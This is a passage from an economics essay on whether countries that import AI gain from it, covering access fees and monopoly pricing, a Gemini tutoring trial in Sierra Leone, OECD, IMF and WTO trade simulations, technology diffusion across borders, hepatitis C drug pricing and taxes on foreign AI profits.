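- Y₀ and Y₁ are national income before and after AI, measured against prices in the rest of the economy.
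- α is the share of spending that goes on accountancy, and σ is how readily customers switch between firms.

Fees and lost income could leave a country hardly any richer, even if AI halves the cost of a service. Suppose α = 0.5, σ = 3 and AI halves the cost of accountancy. With no access fee and no change in income, living standards rise by 41%. If there is an access fee as large as the domestic one, and payments abroad and lower wages reduce income by 10%, the gain shrinks to 4%. A larger fall in income would make the country poorer. These numbers are invented, and in the full model income depends on the fees.

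The supplier can charge only so much, because firms can go back to employing clerks. Athey and Scott Morton call the highest fees that firms will accept the adoption frontier. A monopolist usually charges up to that limit, which leaves firms almost indifferent between using AI and doing without. As other firms adopt AI, clerks' wages fall, which lowers the frontier and forces the supplier to charge less. But if the country loses its trained clerks and the firms that knew how to work with them, going back becomes harder. Athey and Scott Morton warn that this could weaken the country's bargaining position later.

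### How displaced workers can lose twice

A higher price for a machine normally helps the workers it replaces, because some firms go back to hiring them. In Athey and Scott Morton's main model, a small price rise doesn't lead firms to rehire clerks, because each firm uses AI for either all of the clerks' work or none of it. The clerks lose when AI arrives and their wages fall, and again when the supplier raises its fees, because goods become more expensive and no firm rehires them. If a clerk's wage falls from 100 to 85 when AI arrives, and higher fees then raise the cost of living by 5%, the clerk's pay buys only what 81 bought before.

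The second loss is uncertain. Higher fees shrink the accountancy industry, and some of its skilled staff move into other work. If they need unskilled colleagues there, the clerks' wages may recover a little. If skilled and unskilled workers can easily replace each other, both groups end up worse off.

Lehr and Restrepo (2025) find a stronger case for high prices. Using US data, they conclude that an AI company that cared about labour market stability should at first charge more than the price that maximises its profit, particularly if its AI might replace people on low incomes. A company that valued overall welfare should charge close to its costs. The case for high prices is weaker in an importing country, because the extra money goes abroad and the country's government cannot readily use it to help the people who lost their jobs.

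### Why regulating one fee is not enough

If a government caps only the price per unit or only the access fee, the supplier can raise the other. As an extreme case, suppose that in the worked example one public agency buys AI for the whole country, and the government caps the price per unit at 10. The agency would gain 4,050 at that price before paying any access fee, so it would pay a fee of almost 4,050 rather than go without. If the supplier charged that much, the country would keep almost nothing, compared with 1,012.5 at the monopoly price of 55.

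In Athey and Scott Morton's model, an access fee also drives some customers out of business, which limits how high the supplier can set it. They still conclude that a government needs to restrain both fees and help displaced workers move into productive jobs, for instance by spending more on health care and education. They acknowledge that limiting profits too much could discourage companies from developing better AI. A small country would also risk losing the supplier.

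The model shows how a country could lose from cheap AI but does not estimate how likely that is. Its most pessimistic results assume a monopoly, whereas AI suppliers are in a price war this year. But competition in the world market may not reach every country. Athey and Scott Morton point out that some suppliers may not bother to adapt their products for small countries and distribute them there, and that companies which control phone systems or office software can favour their own AI. The model also counts the wages that people lose when AI replaces them in work for customers at home. The rough sum for a country's net gain subtracts lost export earnings but not these wages.

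### A tutoring trial in Sierra Leone

Whether a poor country benefits from cheap AI also depends on whether people there can use it well. One of the clearest tests is a randomised trial of Google's Gemini in Sierra Leone, described in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). The trial ran between October and December 2025 and covered 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over, in 48 mathematics classes at 12 state-supported secondary schools. Within each school and year group, the researchers randomly chose half of the classes to use Gemini's tutoring mode, which is designed to guide pupils towards an answer. They asked the teachers of those classes to use it in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks, a total of 12 hours, but the classes averaged about 15 hours. The other classes had their usual lessons.

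At the end, pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The researchers equate this gain to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. Sixty-nine percent of pupils completed at least 12 hours, which was more than the researchers expected, since take-up of new educational tools is often around 5%. For these pupils, the estimated gain was 0.380 standard deviations.

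The true effect could be much smaller or larger than the estimate, because the 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from 0.027, which is almost nothing, to 0.488. Google helped run the trial of its own product, though an outside firm set the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Nobody yet knows whether the gains last.

Pupils who started out stronger in mathematics benefited more, with the effect growing by 0.195 for each standard deviation in their starting level. This implies a gain of roughly 0.45 for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average and 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below.

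The schools also had a lot of help. Every teacher had five to six hours of training and prepared learning goals and opening questions before each Gemini lesson. Each pair of pupils shared a tablet or desktop computer. EducAid, a UK-registered charity that runs free schools in Sierra Leone, hired local staff and stationed one at every school to charge the devices and fix technical problems. Teachers still reported that weak reading and computer skills held some pupils back. A school without reliable electricity, an internet connection or someone to maintain the devices might get much less from the same software.

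The AI was probably a small part of the cost. Pupils and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages. If Gemini wrote half of them, and each reply used 3,000 input tokens at $2 per million and 1,000 output tokens at $10 per million, the total would be about $900, or roughly a dollar for each pupil in the Gemini classes. Making Gemini free would save the schools only that dollar per pupil, and they would still need the tablets, electricity and trained teachers.

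## Do cheaper imports make up for what a country loses on its own exports?

AI changes the prices of many things countries trade besides AI itself. A country may pay less for foreign software and insurance but also earn less from its own call centres, because customers abroad can get the same work from AI. Its people end up richer if they save more on imports than they lose on exports.

### Why trade pays even with a country that is better at everything

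Suppose the leading AI country can use one unit of compute to make either 100 units of software or 50 units of care, such as monitoring patients by video. In another country, an hour of work makes either 1 unit of software or 2 units of care. To make one more unit of care, the leader gives up 2 units of software, while the other country gives up only half a unit. The other country therefore has a comparative advantage in care.

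Suppose the two countries swap care for software, one unit for one unit. In an hour, a worker in the other country can make 2 units of care and swap one for a unit of software. Making one unit of each at home would take an hour and a half. The leader uses 0.01 units of compute to make each unit of software it exports, but would need 0.02 to make the unit of care it gets in return.

Both countries would still gain from trade if the leader's machines were a thousand times faster at both software and care, provided compute was scarce enough that using it for care meant making less software. Both gain if a unit of care trades for between half a unit and 2 units of software. The less software a unit of care buys, the more of the gain goes to the leader, and a software supplier with no rivals can push that amount down.

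### How a trading partner's progress can make a country poorer

Comparative advantage shows that a country is better off trading than not trading, but not that it will be better off next year than it is today. In *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*, Samuelson (2004) pointed out that if China became better at making what America used to export, American income per head could fall permanently. He accepted that world income per head would still rise.

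Suppose the leader's AI in the example becomes four times better at care, so that a unit of compute makes 200 units of care or, as before, 100 units of software. The leader now gives up half a unit of software for each unit of care it makes, the same as the other country, so it has no reason to pay more than that for imported care. The other country therefore no longer gains from trade. An hour of work there used to provide one unit each of software and care, and now provides two thirds of a unit of each. Its people are a third poorer, even though their own productivity hasn't changed.

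These countries are still no worse off than if they had never traded, which limits how much they can lose. But that limit holds only if they can make their own software again, and a country that has specialised in care for twenty years may have few programmers left.

If the leader had become better at software instead, the other country would probably have gained. Suppose the price settled at 2 units of software for each unit of care. An hour's work in the other country would then provide a unit of care and 2 of software. So AI in the leading country tends to help other countries when it improves the production of what they import, and to hurt them when it improves the production of what they export.

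In 2004, Americans worried about losing call-centre and programming jobs to countries such as India. *An elder challenges outsourcing's orthodoxy* (Investment Executive, 2004) reports that Samuelson called it "dead wrong" to assume that the winners' gains must exceed the losers' losses. India now sells call-centre and programming services, and American AI is getting better at providing them.

### The OECD's estimate

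The most detailed estimate of these effects comes from Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, a study for the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. For each industry in each country, they estimate how much AI will raise productivity over ten years:

productivity gain = gain per task × share of tasks exposed to AI × rise in the share of firms using AI

The assumed gain per task is 30%, an average from experiments on how much AI helps workers. A task counts as exposed if AI lets people do it at least 50% faster. With the language models of 2023, 20% of tasks in India and 40% in Luxembourg are exposed. With extra software built on those models, the range is just over 30% to 60%. In an industry where half the tasks are exposed and the share of firms using AI rises by 40 percentage points, productivity would rise by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%.

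The biggest differences between countries are in adoption. Filippucci and colleagues estimate that about 4% of firms in the average OECD country used AI in their core business, such as making their products, in 2024, compared with 7% in Ireland and 0.2% in Mexico. They assume that AI spreads along the same S-shaped curve as earlier technologies, slowly at first and then quickly, so countries that start further behind reach the fast part later.

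They feed the results into a model of trade between 76 countries in 45 industries, using trade patterns from 2019. Industries that become more productive cut their prices, customers switch between suppliers, and workers move to other industries in the same country. The outcome is the change in real income per person, which takes account of what a country's exports can buy. The three main scenarios give these results for OECD countries:

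| Scenario | AI spreads as fast as | Capabilities | Extra income growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Electricity | 2023 language models | 0.03 to 0.4 |
| Central | Computers and the internet | The same models with extra software | 0.1 to 0.95 |
| Fast | Mobile phones | The same models with extra software | 0.2 to 1.2 |

In the central scenario, after ten years AI would make the average person about 10% richer in the countries that gain most and about 1% richer in those that gain least. Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States are near the top because they have large finance and technology industries and adopt AI quickly. Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom. If every country adopted AI as widely as the United States, AI would add about 0.7 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth even in the countries that gain least, instead of 0.1.

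The fast scenario may be closer to what is happening. Business use of AI grew by about half between 2024 and 2025 in both the European Union and the United States, according to official surveys. Filippucci and colleagues calculate that if adoption kept following such a curve, about 60% of firms would use AI in ten years, as in the fast scenario.

### Domestic gains, foreign gains and competitiveness

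Filippucci and colleagues divide each country's gain into three parts. If Portuguese accountants use AI and charge Portuguese customers less, for example, the saving is part of the domestic contribution. If AI makes Irish software cheaper for Portuguese buyers, that saving is part of the foreign contribution. The third part is a competitiveness effect, which is positive if Portuguese firms win customers from foreign rivals and negative if they lose customers to them.

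Cheaper imports provide up to half of the total gain in central and eastern European countries, and sometimes more than half in Latin America, though the total gains in both regions are small. Mexico, Colombia and Costa Rica lose some of the benefit because their exporters become less competitive, while countries that adopt AI quickly tend to gain slightly from changes in competitiveness.

Filippucci and colleagues tested whether a country could rely on cheaper imports alone by rerunning their model for each country, assuming that it adopted no AI while all the others did. The median OECD country's income grew only about 0.03 percentage points a year faster, which left it 0.3% higher after a decade. The gains from cheaper imports only slightly outweighed what the country's firms lost to foreign rivals.

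The loss of competitiveness was largest in countries that sell what AI makes cheaper. Britain, which specialises in finance, and Israel, which specialises in technology services, lost about 0.2 points a year this way, a quarter of what they would gain by adopting AI. Luxembourg, one of the world's most open economies, was left with a gain of only 0.03 points. Exporters of oil and other commodities also lost a lot, because buyers can easily switch to another country's supply.

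This experiment describes a country whose firms use no AI at all, foreign or domestic. An AI importer is unlikely to face anything that harsh, because a country can adopt AI without owning any. A Portuguese accountant who uses an American model, for example, counts as a Portuguese adopter. The experiment suggests that most of the benefit comes from using AI, and much less from buying what other people make with it.

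### Learning from trading partners

Trade could also speed up adoption. A Mexican shop that buys from an American warehouse run with AI might start using similar software to manage its own stock. Filippucci and colleagues add this effect to their adoption forecasts:

extra adoption = β × sum over suppliers of (share of inputs from that supplier × its country's lead in adoption)

A country learns only from countries that are ahead of it, and β sets how fast it learns. Suppose American inputs are worth 20% of a Mexican industry's output, and American adoption is 5 percentage points higher than Mexican adoption. If β is 1, Mexican adoption rises by an extra percentage point over the decade.

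Nobody has measured β for AI. In one scenario, Filippucci and colleagues take it from research on how patented ideas spread between countries, and the extra gains are small. In another, they make learning about six times stronger, and Mexico's total gain from AI triples from roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points a year. The gains of Chile, Costa Rica and Colombia rise by 40% to 90%, and those of Greece and several central and eastern European countries by 30% to 40%.

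Filippucci and colleagues chose the stronger β to produce a particular result, so the tripling is not a forecast. They thought it unrealistic that Latin America, with its close trade links to the United States, would adopt AI much more slowly than Greece. So they raised β until adoption in the four Latin American members grew as much as in the EU members that gain least. Even with the higher β, the ranking of countries hardly changed.

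### What the OECD model leaves out

Filippucci and colleagues leave out the cost of AI and the profits of the companies that sell it. They argue that competition should keep AI cheap over the next ten years unless strong monopolies emerge. But a country that imports AI pays foreign suppliers even when prices are competitive. If AI raises the country's income by 1% and it pays those suppliers 0.5% of its income, it keeps half of the gain, and it could keep less if a monopolist sets the price.

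The model also leaves out the possibility that companies will use AI to bring customer service and similar work back from abroad. This could be the most important effect for countries that sell such work. The model doesn't include a possible benefit to small exporters either: AI might make translation and foreign paperwork cheaper for them.

### Why the IMF and the WTO get different results

Two other international bodies, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Trade Organization (WTO), have published similar simulations. The IMF's *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) starts with earlier estimates that AI will raise productivity in Britain by 1.3% to 3.4% over ten years. It scales them for other regions, including the United States, by the share of jobs AI could affect and by how prepared the region is, for example in its internet connections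 and skills. A region with half the American share of affected jobs and half the American preparedness gets a quarter of the American productivity gain.

In the more optimistic case, AI raises US productivity by 4.3% over ten years. US output ends up about 5.5% higher than it would otherwise have been, compared with 4.4% for the EU and Switzerland, 3.5% for China and 2.7% for low-income countries. In the pessimistic case, every gain is about a third as large.

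The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* gives larger numbers. It projects that AI will raise world output by 12% to 13% and world trade by 34% to 37% by 2040. If poorer countries do not catch up in digital infrastructure, low-income countries would gain 7.6% and high-income countries 13.7%. If they catch up in both infrastructure and how well they use AI, low-income countries would gain 15.3% and high-income countries 12.4%.

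Much of the difference disappears when the gains are spread evenly over the years:

| Model and case | Period | Larger gain, % a year | Smaller gain, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, central | 10 years | 0.95 (top of the range) | 0.1 (bottom of the range) |
| IMF, optimistic | 10 years | 0.5 (United States) | 0.3 (low-income countries) |
| WTO, no catching up | 15 years | 0.9 (high-income countries) | 0.5 (low-income countries) |
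| WTO, most catching up | 15 years | 1.0 (low-income countries) | 0.8 (high-income countries) |

The WTO also assumes that AI makes trade itself cheaper, and about half of the extra trade comes from this assumption. The WTO's *Making trade and AI work together to the benefit of all* (2026) assumes that AI would cut translation-related trade costs by 25.5% and logistics costs by 19.5%. These figures are little more than informed guesses, because they come from a survey in which only 158 businesses reported the savings they expected.

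Poor countries do best in the WTO's results partly because the cases in which they catch up also assume a different type of AI. *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth*, by Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues, explains that these cases assume more basic AI, which gives less-skilled workers a larger boost, while the case without catching up assumes advanced AI that mainly helps highly skilled workers. AI has become more advanced since the paper was written, so the case without catching up, which is less equal, may be the better guide.

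The OECD's range is the widest because it relies on estimates of how many firms use AI in each country, which vary much more than the IMF's index of preparedness. The OECD's estimates for Latin America are also uncertain because they come from a statistical prediction rather than surveys of firms there.

The IMF and WTO models measure output, while the OECD model measures what people's income can buy. If the world price of call-centre work halves and a country answers as many calls as before, its output at constant prices is unchanged, but its people can afford fewer imports. The OECD's results are therefore the most relevant to whether cheaper imports make up for lost exports.

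The IMF model by Cerutti and colleagues also assumes that buyers don't readily switch suppliers when prices change. If one region's AI-intensive goods and services become 10% more expensive relative to another's, buyers reduce their relative purchases by only about 6%, so the region's exporters earn slightly more than before relative to their rivals. This may be reasonable for specialised machinery, but call centres could lose most of their business to cheaper AI.

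The WTO's results are more encouraging for countries with no AI companies of their own. Countries that import AI services gain between 10.7% and 13.0%, not much less than the 13.0% to 13.8% for those that export them. In another scenario, countries that are weak at producing AI services become much better at it, which adds almost nothing to their income. The WTO says this is because countries can easily import AI, and because AI services will make up only about 2% of world output in 2040.

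### If AI becomes much more capable

All three models assume AI far weaker than the transformative kind. The OECD's list of exposed tasks is based on what language models could do in 2023, without robots, and today's language models can already do much more. Multiplying the results by ten would not correct for this. Competitiveness effects are small in the OECD's central scenario because every country becomes somewhat more productive. Filippucci and colleagues note that when productivity gains differ more sharply, the results depend more on how easily buyers switch between suppliers, and nobody knows how easily they would switch to transformative AI.

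Some imports might become more expensive. AI could cut the price of software, design and legal advice to almost nothing, while people made rich by AI bid up the price of fuel, fertiliser and meat. A country that imports mostly fuel and food could then lose on both its exports and its imports. This would depend largely on whether AI also helped to produce more of these goods.

### India, the Philippines and other service exporters

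India is one of the countries with the most at stake. Filippucci and colleagues find that the five industries most exposed to AI, which include finance, information technology and professional services, provide nearly 30% of India's exports. The share is about 40% in Britain, Ireland and Israel, but these countries are richer and can more easily support people who lose their jobs.

Suppose a country's exports are worth 20% of its income, and 30% of those exports are services exposed to AI. These services bring in 6% of its income. If AI cuts their world price by a third, and the country sells as much as before with the same production costs, it loses 2% of its income. Suppose its imports are also worth 20% of its income, but only 10% of them are exposed services. Paying a third less for these saves about 0.7% of its income. Overall, the country loses about 1.3% of its income because it exports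 three times as much of these services as it imports.

India could avoid much of the loss by using AI itself. If its firms' costs fall as fast as the price of what they export, they can do the same work with fewer people, freeing the rest for other jobs. It is unclear how widely Indian firms use AI. A statistical prediction based on India's infrastructure, skills and research suggests that only 0.04% of firms used AI in their core business in 2024, but several surveys suggest that use was about 50% higher than in the United States, or roughly 9% of firms. With the higher figure, India's gain is among the largest outside the OECD, between 0.4 and 1 point a year across the three scenarios.

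Even widespread use of AI may not protect export earnings. Suppose every software company in India uses AI and competition halves the price of their work. If foreign customers buy only 20% more, earnings fall by 40%. Samuelson also warned that a country that gets better at making its own exports can become poorer if buyers respond to lower prices by buying only a little more. Workers who were no longer needed would have to find other work that paid reasonably well, which is harder if AI is also doing that work.

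But there are reasons to expect demand to grow. The WTO cites a study which found that automatic translation on eBay raised American exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America by 17.5% in quantity and 13.1% in value. Similar tools could help an accountant in Manila or Nairobi win customers in Germany. In another study the WTO cites, AI helped customer-support workers resolve 15% more problems an hour, and less experienced workers improved in both speed and quality. This kind of help makes workers more attractive to foreign clients, unless AI can answer the calls without them.

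The WTO expects trade in services that can be delivered online to grow by about 40% because of AI, but India and the Philippines may not share in that growth. The total includes AI services themselves, which come from only a few regions, so it could grow quickly even if their call centres lost customers.

The Philippines depends on foreign customers in two ways. People in Manila answer calls for companies abroad, and Filipino nurses, builders, sailors and domestic workers working overseas send home part of their pay. These remittances are also a kind of export income, except that the worker travels to the customer. The rough sum for a country's net gain should therefore count any fall in remittances as part of L, the lost export earnings.

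The Philippines' remittances will probably hold up for longer than its call-centre income, because a model that can handle an insurance claim still can't lift a patient out of bed. Remittances might grow for a while, since people who become rich through AI may want larger houses and more help at home. But office workers who lose their jobs in richer countries may compete for the same work, and governments there may respond by admitting fewer migrants. Once robots can do care and building work cheaply, the Philippines could lose its remittances too.

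## How would scientific discoveries made with AI abroad reach other countries?

AI could make existing goods and services cheaper. It may also help discover things that nobody can make yet, such as a better malaria vaccine or a battery without cobalt. Other countries could benefit from these discoveries even if they never bought an AI service. This benefit is D in the rough sum for a country's net gain.

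Any number of people can use a discovery at once. If a farmer borrows her neighbour's tractor, he has to do without it, but if she copies his way of spacing maize, they can both use it. Economists call such knowledge non-rival. Keller (2004), in *International Technology Diffusion*, a survey of how technology spreads between countries, explains that one more user adds almost nothing to the cost. Making a discovery can be very expensive, so inventors try to stop others from using it through secrecy or patents. A patent gives its holder a temporary monopoly, usually for twenty years from the application, in return for publishing how the invention works.

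Suppose an American company uses AI to find a better battery. A Korean engineer can read the patent and look for a variant it doesn't cover. Once the battery is on sale, a rival can cut one open to study it. A Polish bus company can benefit from buying the batteries without learning how they work. Keller considers this a weak form of diffusion because the knowledge stays abroad. If the company opens a plant in Mexico, it has to train people there, and some of them will later work for someone else. An Indian chemist who has spent ten years in the company's laboratory may take that knowledge home. Eventually the patent expires, and anyone may make the battery.

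Transferring knowledge can be expensive even when everyone involved wants to share it. Keller cites a study in which companies spent, on average, almost 20% of a project's total cost on transferring the technology. One reason is that engineers cannot fully write down much of what they know how to do. Newcomers usually learn this tacit knowledge by working beside them.

### How little of the value innovators keep

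The economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of an innovation's value American innovators kept between 1948 and 2001. He looked at whether higher productivity led mainly to lower prices for customers or to profits above the normal return on investment. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of his paper, innovators captured about 7% of the benefit in the first year. Their extra profits then shrank by 20% a year as rivals copied their innovations, patents expired and better products appeared. Over the life of an innovation, they kept about 2.2% of its value.

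For example, if an invention is worth $100 million a year to society, permanently, the innovator makes $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and about $35 million in total, while everyone else goes on benefiting. If future income is worth 9% less for each year of waiting, the innovator's share of the invention's total value is 2.2%.

This is an average for American business, and drug companies with strong patents can keep far more. It also doesn't measure how much of the remaining 98% went abroad, since most of the customers were American. Investors have misjudged the innovators' share before. Technology stocks rose by about $6 trillion in the late 1990s, and Nordhaus calculated that this would have made sense if the companies could keep 90% of the value they created. His own estimate of their share justified a rise of only about $400 billion. But an AI company might keep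 more than past innovators did if it used its best system only in-house and sold products that were hard to copy.

### How much growth comes from foreign research

Coe and Helpman (1993), in *International R&D Spillovers*, compared productivity in 22 countries with the research that each country and its trading partners had paid for. They used data for 1971 to 1990 and gave more weight to research in the countries from which a country imported most. Their simplest equation was:

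log F = a + b × log(home research) + c × log(foreign research)

F is total factor productivity, and a is a constant for each country. The numbers b and c are the percentage increases in productivity when the stock of home and foreign research, respectively, grows by 1%. For the smaller countries, Keller reports values of about 0.08 for b and 0.12 for c in the published version, so 10% more research raised productivity by about 0.8% if it was done at home and 1.2% if it was done abroad. In the seven largest economies, home research mattered about four times as much as foreign research. Coe and Helpman calculated that trading partners received about a quarter of the worldwide benefits of research in those seven economies.

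Countries' productivity can rise together for reasons unrelated to research, and one group of critics found no clear effect of foreign research using a newer statistical method. Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister (2008), in *International R&D Spillovers and Institutions*, repeated the analysis for 24 countries with data up to 2004. They still found the effect, although in the simplest version of the analysis it was smaller once they accounted for years of schooling. Countries with better universities, easier conditions for business and stronger patent protection gained more from research abroad.

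Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum used patents to trace where growth came from. Inventors have to apply separately in each country where they want protection, and pay for fees and translation each time (Eaton 1999, *Technology and the Global Economy*). A French inventor who applies in Japan presumably expects someone there to use the invention. Eaton and Kortum combined data on where inventors applied with data on research and productivity, and allowed for each country's market size and patenting costs.

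In *Trade in ideas patenting and productivity in the OECD*, Eaton and Kortum (1996) concluded that more than half of the growth in every country they studied came from innovation in the United States, Germany and Japan. In an earlier study of the five leading research economies, *International Patenting and Technology Diffusion*, Eaton and Kortum (1994) found that even in the United States, about half of productivity growth came from foreign technology. American inventors earned 98% of their revenue at home, so other countries paid very little for the American inventions they used. For most countries, Keller puts the foreign share of productivity growth at 90% or more.

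Coe and Helpman's method ties the spread of knowledge between countries to imports, while Eaton concludes that trade barriers were too high for knowledge to have spread mainly through goods, and that most of the benefit came from the ideas themselves. If Eaton is right, a country that buys the newest machines but has few people who can understand the ideas behind them will miss most of the gain.

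Knowledge also spread slowly. Eaton and Kortum's estimates imply that an invention typically took about eleven years to pass from one leading economy to another. Keller estimated that the benefit of foreign research halved with every extra 1,200 kilometres, although distance mattered much less in the early 1990s than in the late 1970s.

The gains still appear to be large in more recent data. *Globalization Helps Spread Knowledge and Technology Across Borders* (Aslam, Eugster and colleagues, 2018) estimates that knowledge from the five leading countries added about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth in an average industry elsewhere between 2004 and 2014, or about 40% of the total.

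### Longer lives at the same income

Some of the most valuable discoveries hardly show up in income statistics. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston compared life expectancy with income per head in the 1930s and the 1960s. People in richer countries lived longer in both periods, but people in the 1960s also lived longer than people in equally rich countries had in the 1930s. *Mortality and development revisited* (1985) gives the average difference as 9.7 years.

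Preston attributed the extra years to medical progress. Antibiotics, vaccines and insecticides had reached many countries that hadn't invented them. But *Education and Health* notes that he was cautious about cause and effect, and that his later analysis linked a rise of 10 percentage points in literacy to about two more years of life. People who can read may find it easier to follow a treatment or prevent an infection, so part of the gain probably depended on each country's own schooling.

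### The price of a hepatitis C cure

In December 2013 the American company Gilead began selling sofosbuvir, a drug that cures most people of hepatitis C when they take it with other medicines. A twelve-week course had a US list price of $84,000. In 2014 Egypt, which had one of the world's highest infection rates, negotiated a price of $900. That September, Gilead licensed Indian companies to make the drug for 91 mostly poorer countries, and the first Indian versions went on sale in March 2015. By 2023, large buyers in poorer countries could buy a twelve-week course of sofosbuvir and a second drug for about $60.

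Countries covered by Gilead's licence didn't have to wait for its American patents to expire, but the licence at first left out several middle-income countries, including Brazil, China and Malaysia. In 2017 Malaysia's government authorised the use of generic versions of the drug without Gilead's consent. A country's access to a discovery can therefore depend on whether its income is below a company's cutoff.

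AI could greatly reduce the cost of finding new drugs without lowering their prices. While a patent lasts, a drug's price depends mainly on what buyers will pay and whether they have an alternative. AI might do more to lower prices by helping researchers find alternatives sooner. When the American company AbbVie launched a hepatitis C treatment in 2017 to compete with sofosbuvir, an earlier drug, it set a US list price of $26,400, less than a third of sofosbuvir's original price.

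Most people with hepatitis C don't know they have it, so cheap pills alone would not have cured many Egyptians. Between October 2018 and April 2019, Egypt tested nearly 50 million people and offered treatment to those infected.

### Proofs, proteins and broken codes

By 2026, AI was producing new results in mathematics, biology and cryptography, but some of these are much easier to share than others.

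A published mathematical proof is among the easiest discoveries to share. A mathematician in Lagos can check it and build on it the day it appears, and the company that found it would usually gain little by hiding it. But publishing a proof doesn't give other countries access to the AI system that found it, so they don't gain the ability to produce more proofs like it.

A design for a new protein can be emailed abroad, but someone still has to make the protein and test it. If the protein is to become a medicine, years of trials may follow. The company that designed it may publish its best design but withhold the results of hundreds of failed ones, even though those results would save a foreign laboratory a great deal of work.

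There can be good reasons to keep a discovery in cryptography secret. If AI finds a way to break a code that banks use, publishing the method would help criminals until the banks switched to another. Even publishing a repair can be risky, as the AI-written attacks based on Firefox's security fixes showed. The discoverer may therefore warn its own government and a few large companies first. Countries that aren't told remain exposed for longer, and a government that knows about the weakness could use it to read their messages.

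### Why rival companies would spread technology

Davidson expects much more technology to cross borders after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do almost any work people can. In the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, he imagines that the United States develops AGI first. It then has a huge supply of mental labour, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are in other countries. American AI companies could make a lot of money by combining that mental labour with those foreign resources.

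An American AI system might show workers in a German factory how to use their existing machines to build better robots. Those robots could then build the next generation, also in Germany. The German firm might keep most of the gain if several American AI companies competed for the work, but much less if there were only one. Either way, the new machines would be in Germany, where they would be hard to keep secret.

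Davidson also doubts that companies could prevent copying if they tried. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, it published a chart showing that the model performed better when given more computing time. He thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of any model they can buy access to, and take apart any robot or chip.

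Some large questions remain open. American companies might use their profits to buy factories around the world, in which case the income from robots in Germany, for example, would go abroad. The companies might also instruct their AI not to help customers copy what it had shown them.

### If AI systems hold the knowledge

In the past, much knowledge leaked through people. Engineers change jobs, talk to friends and sometimes take bribes. If thousands of copies of an AI model make a discovery inside a data centre, people may not understand it well enough to leak it, and the copies won't move to a competitor. Hackers could still try to steal the model, but its owner would probably have better AI for defence than the hackers would have for attack.

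Copying might also be too slow. If research in the leading country ran a hundred times faster than today, six months would bring fifty years of progress at today's pace. German engineers who spent those six months taking apart a new robot would learn how to build something badly out of date.

This is much less of a problem if the engineers have good AI too. Someone with a working robot to study starts with more than its inventor had, and AI should speed up copying as well as inventing. Whether the engineers could get good enough AI would depend largely on competition. If several companies sold similar models, one of them would probably be willing to help a German firm copy a robot that another company had designed. If a single company owned both the best AI and the robot design, it would have a strong reason to refuse. Rapid progress might also slow before the leader had rebuilt its factories,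 which would give others time to catch up.

The argument about leaks gives a country more reason to worry about its position relative to the leader than about its living standards. A Ghanaian patient can benefit from a drug without anyone in Ghana knowing how it was discovered, as long as the clinic can buy it at a price it can afford. But if nobody outside the leading company can make the drug, there will be no generic version to bring the price down.

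The leader's government could also restrict sales of new products and designs, as well as the AI models themselves. Luintel and Khan studied ten rich countries in *Are International R&D Spillovers Costly for the United States?* and concluded that the United States appeared to lose on balance from international research spillovers. This may be because foreign firms use what they learn to win customers from American ones. But Aslam and colleagues found that the technology leaders benefit from one another's innovations, so a leader that closed itself off would risk losing those benefits. That risk would be less of a deterrent if the leader's AI made nearly all the important discoveries, because other countries would have little to offer in return.

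Davidson adds that a ban on foreign sales might push customers towards Chinese suppliers. He sees more danger if a small group seized power in the United States and used obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy. The group could then stop foreign sales without the companies' cooperation.

### What a country needs to use a discovery

Absorptive capacity is economists' term for the skills and research experience that let a country use foreign knowledge. One study that Keller cites followed American companies' investments in forty countries between 1966 and 1994. Richer host countries gained more in productivity than poorer ones, apparently because many poorer countries had too little schooling to benefit. Another study found that, among industries equally far behind the leader, those that spent more on research caught up faster, partly because their own researchers helped them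 understand what others had discovered.

Attempting advanced products does not replace this experience. Keller contrasts India with South Korea and Hong Kong. India tried to make advanced products behind high trade barriers and ended up with low quality by international standards. South Korea and Hong Kong began with simple goods for demanding foreign customers and gradually moved on to harder ones.

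AI could supply some of the missing expertise. Suppose Ghana wants to make a new vaccine that AI discovered in Boston. A model could translate the instructions, answer a technician's questions at any hour and spot mistakes through a camera. If AI developed the production method, the model might also have much of the tacit knowledge that a visiting engineer used to provide. Distance from Boston would then matter much less, provided the model's owner let Ghana use it.

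Laboratories and factories are hard to replace with AI. AI can reduce the number of experiments needed by suggesting which ones to run, but to make a vaccine, Ghana would still need clean rooms, refrigeration, chemicals and reliable electricity. Capable robots could do more of the work, but they would cost money too. For a small country, importing the finished vaccine would often be cheaper than making it.

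AI could also help a small regulator read thousands of pages of trial results and compare them with decisions made elsewhere. But it could not shorten a two-year trial meant to test whether protection lasts two years. Ghana could avoid repeating some of this work by relying on a trusted foreign regulator's approval, but its officials would still have to watch for fake vaccines and side effects, and nurses would still have to reach the villages before the vaccine spoiled.

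## Which taxes reach the profits of AI models owned abroad?

When a foreign AI company makes a large profit in a country, ordinary corporate tax usually collects very little of it. The tax applies to what a company has left after its costs, and fees for using foreign software count as costs.

Suppose the British subsidiary of an American AI company sells £100 million of AI services a year. It spends £8 million on its London office and pays its parent a licence fee of £90 million for the right to sell the model. That leaves £2 million of taxable profit, on which it owes £500,000 at Britain's 25% rate. Most of the licence fee may be profit too, but the group reports that profit in another country. Tax officials can object that the fee is too high, since companies in the same group are supposed to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay. That price is hard to estimate when nobody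 else sells the model.

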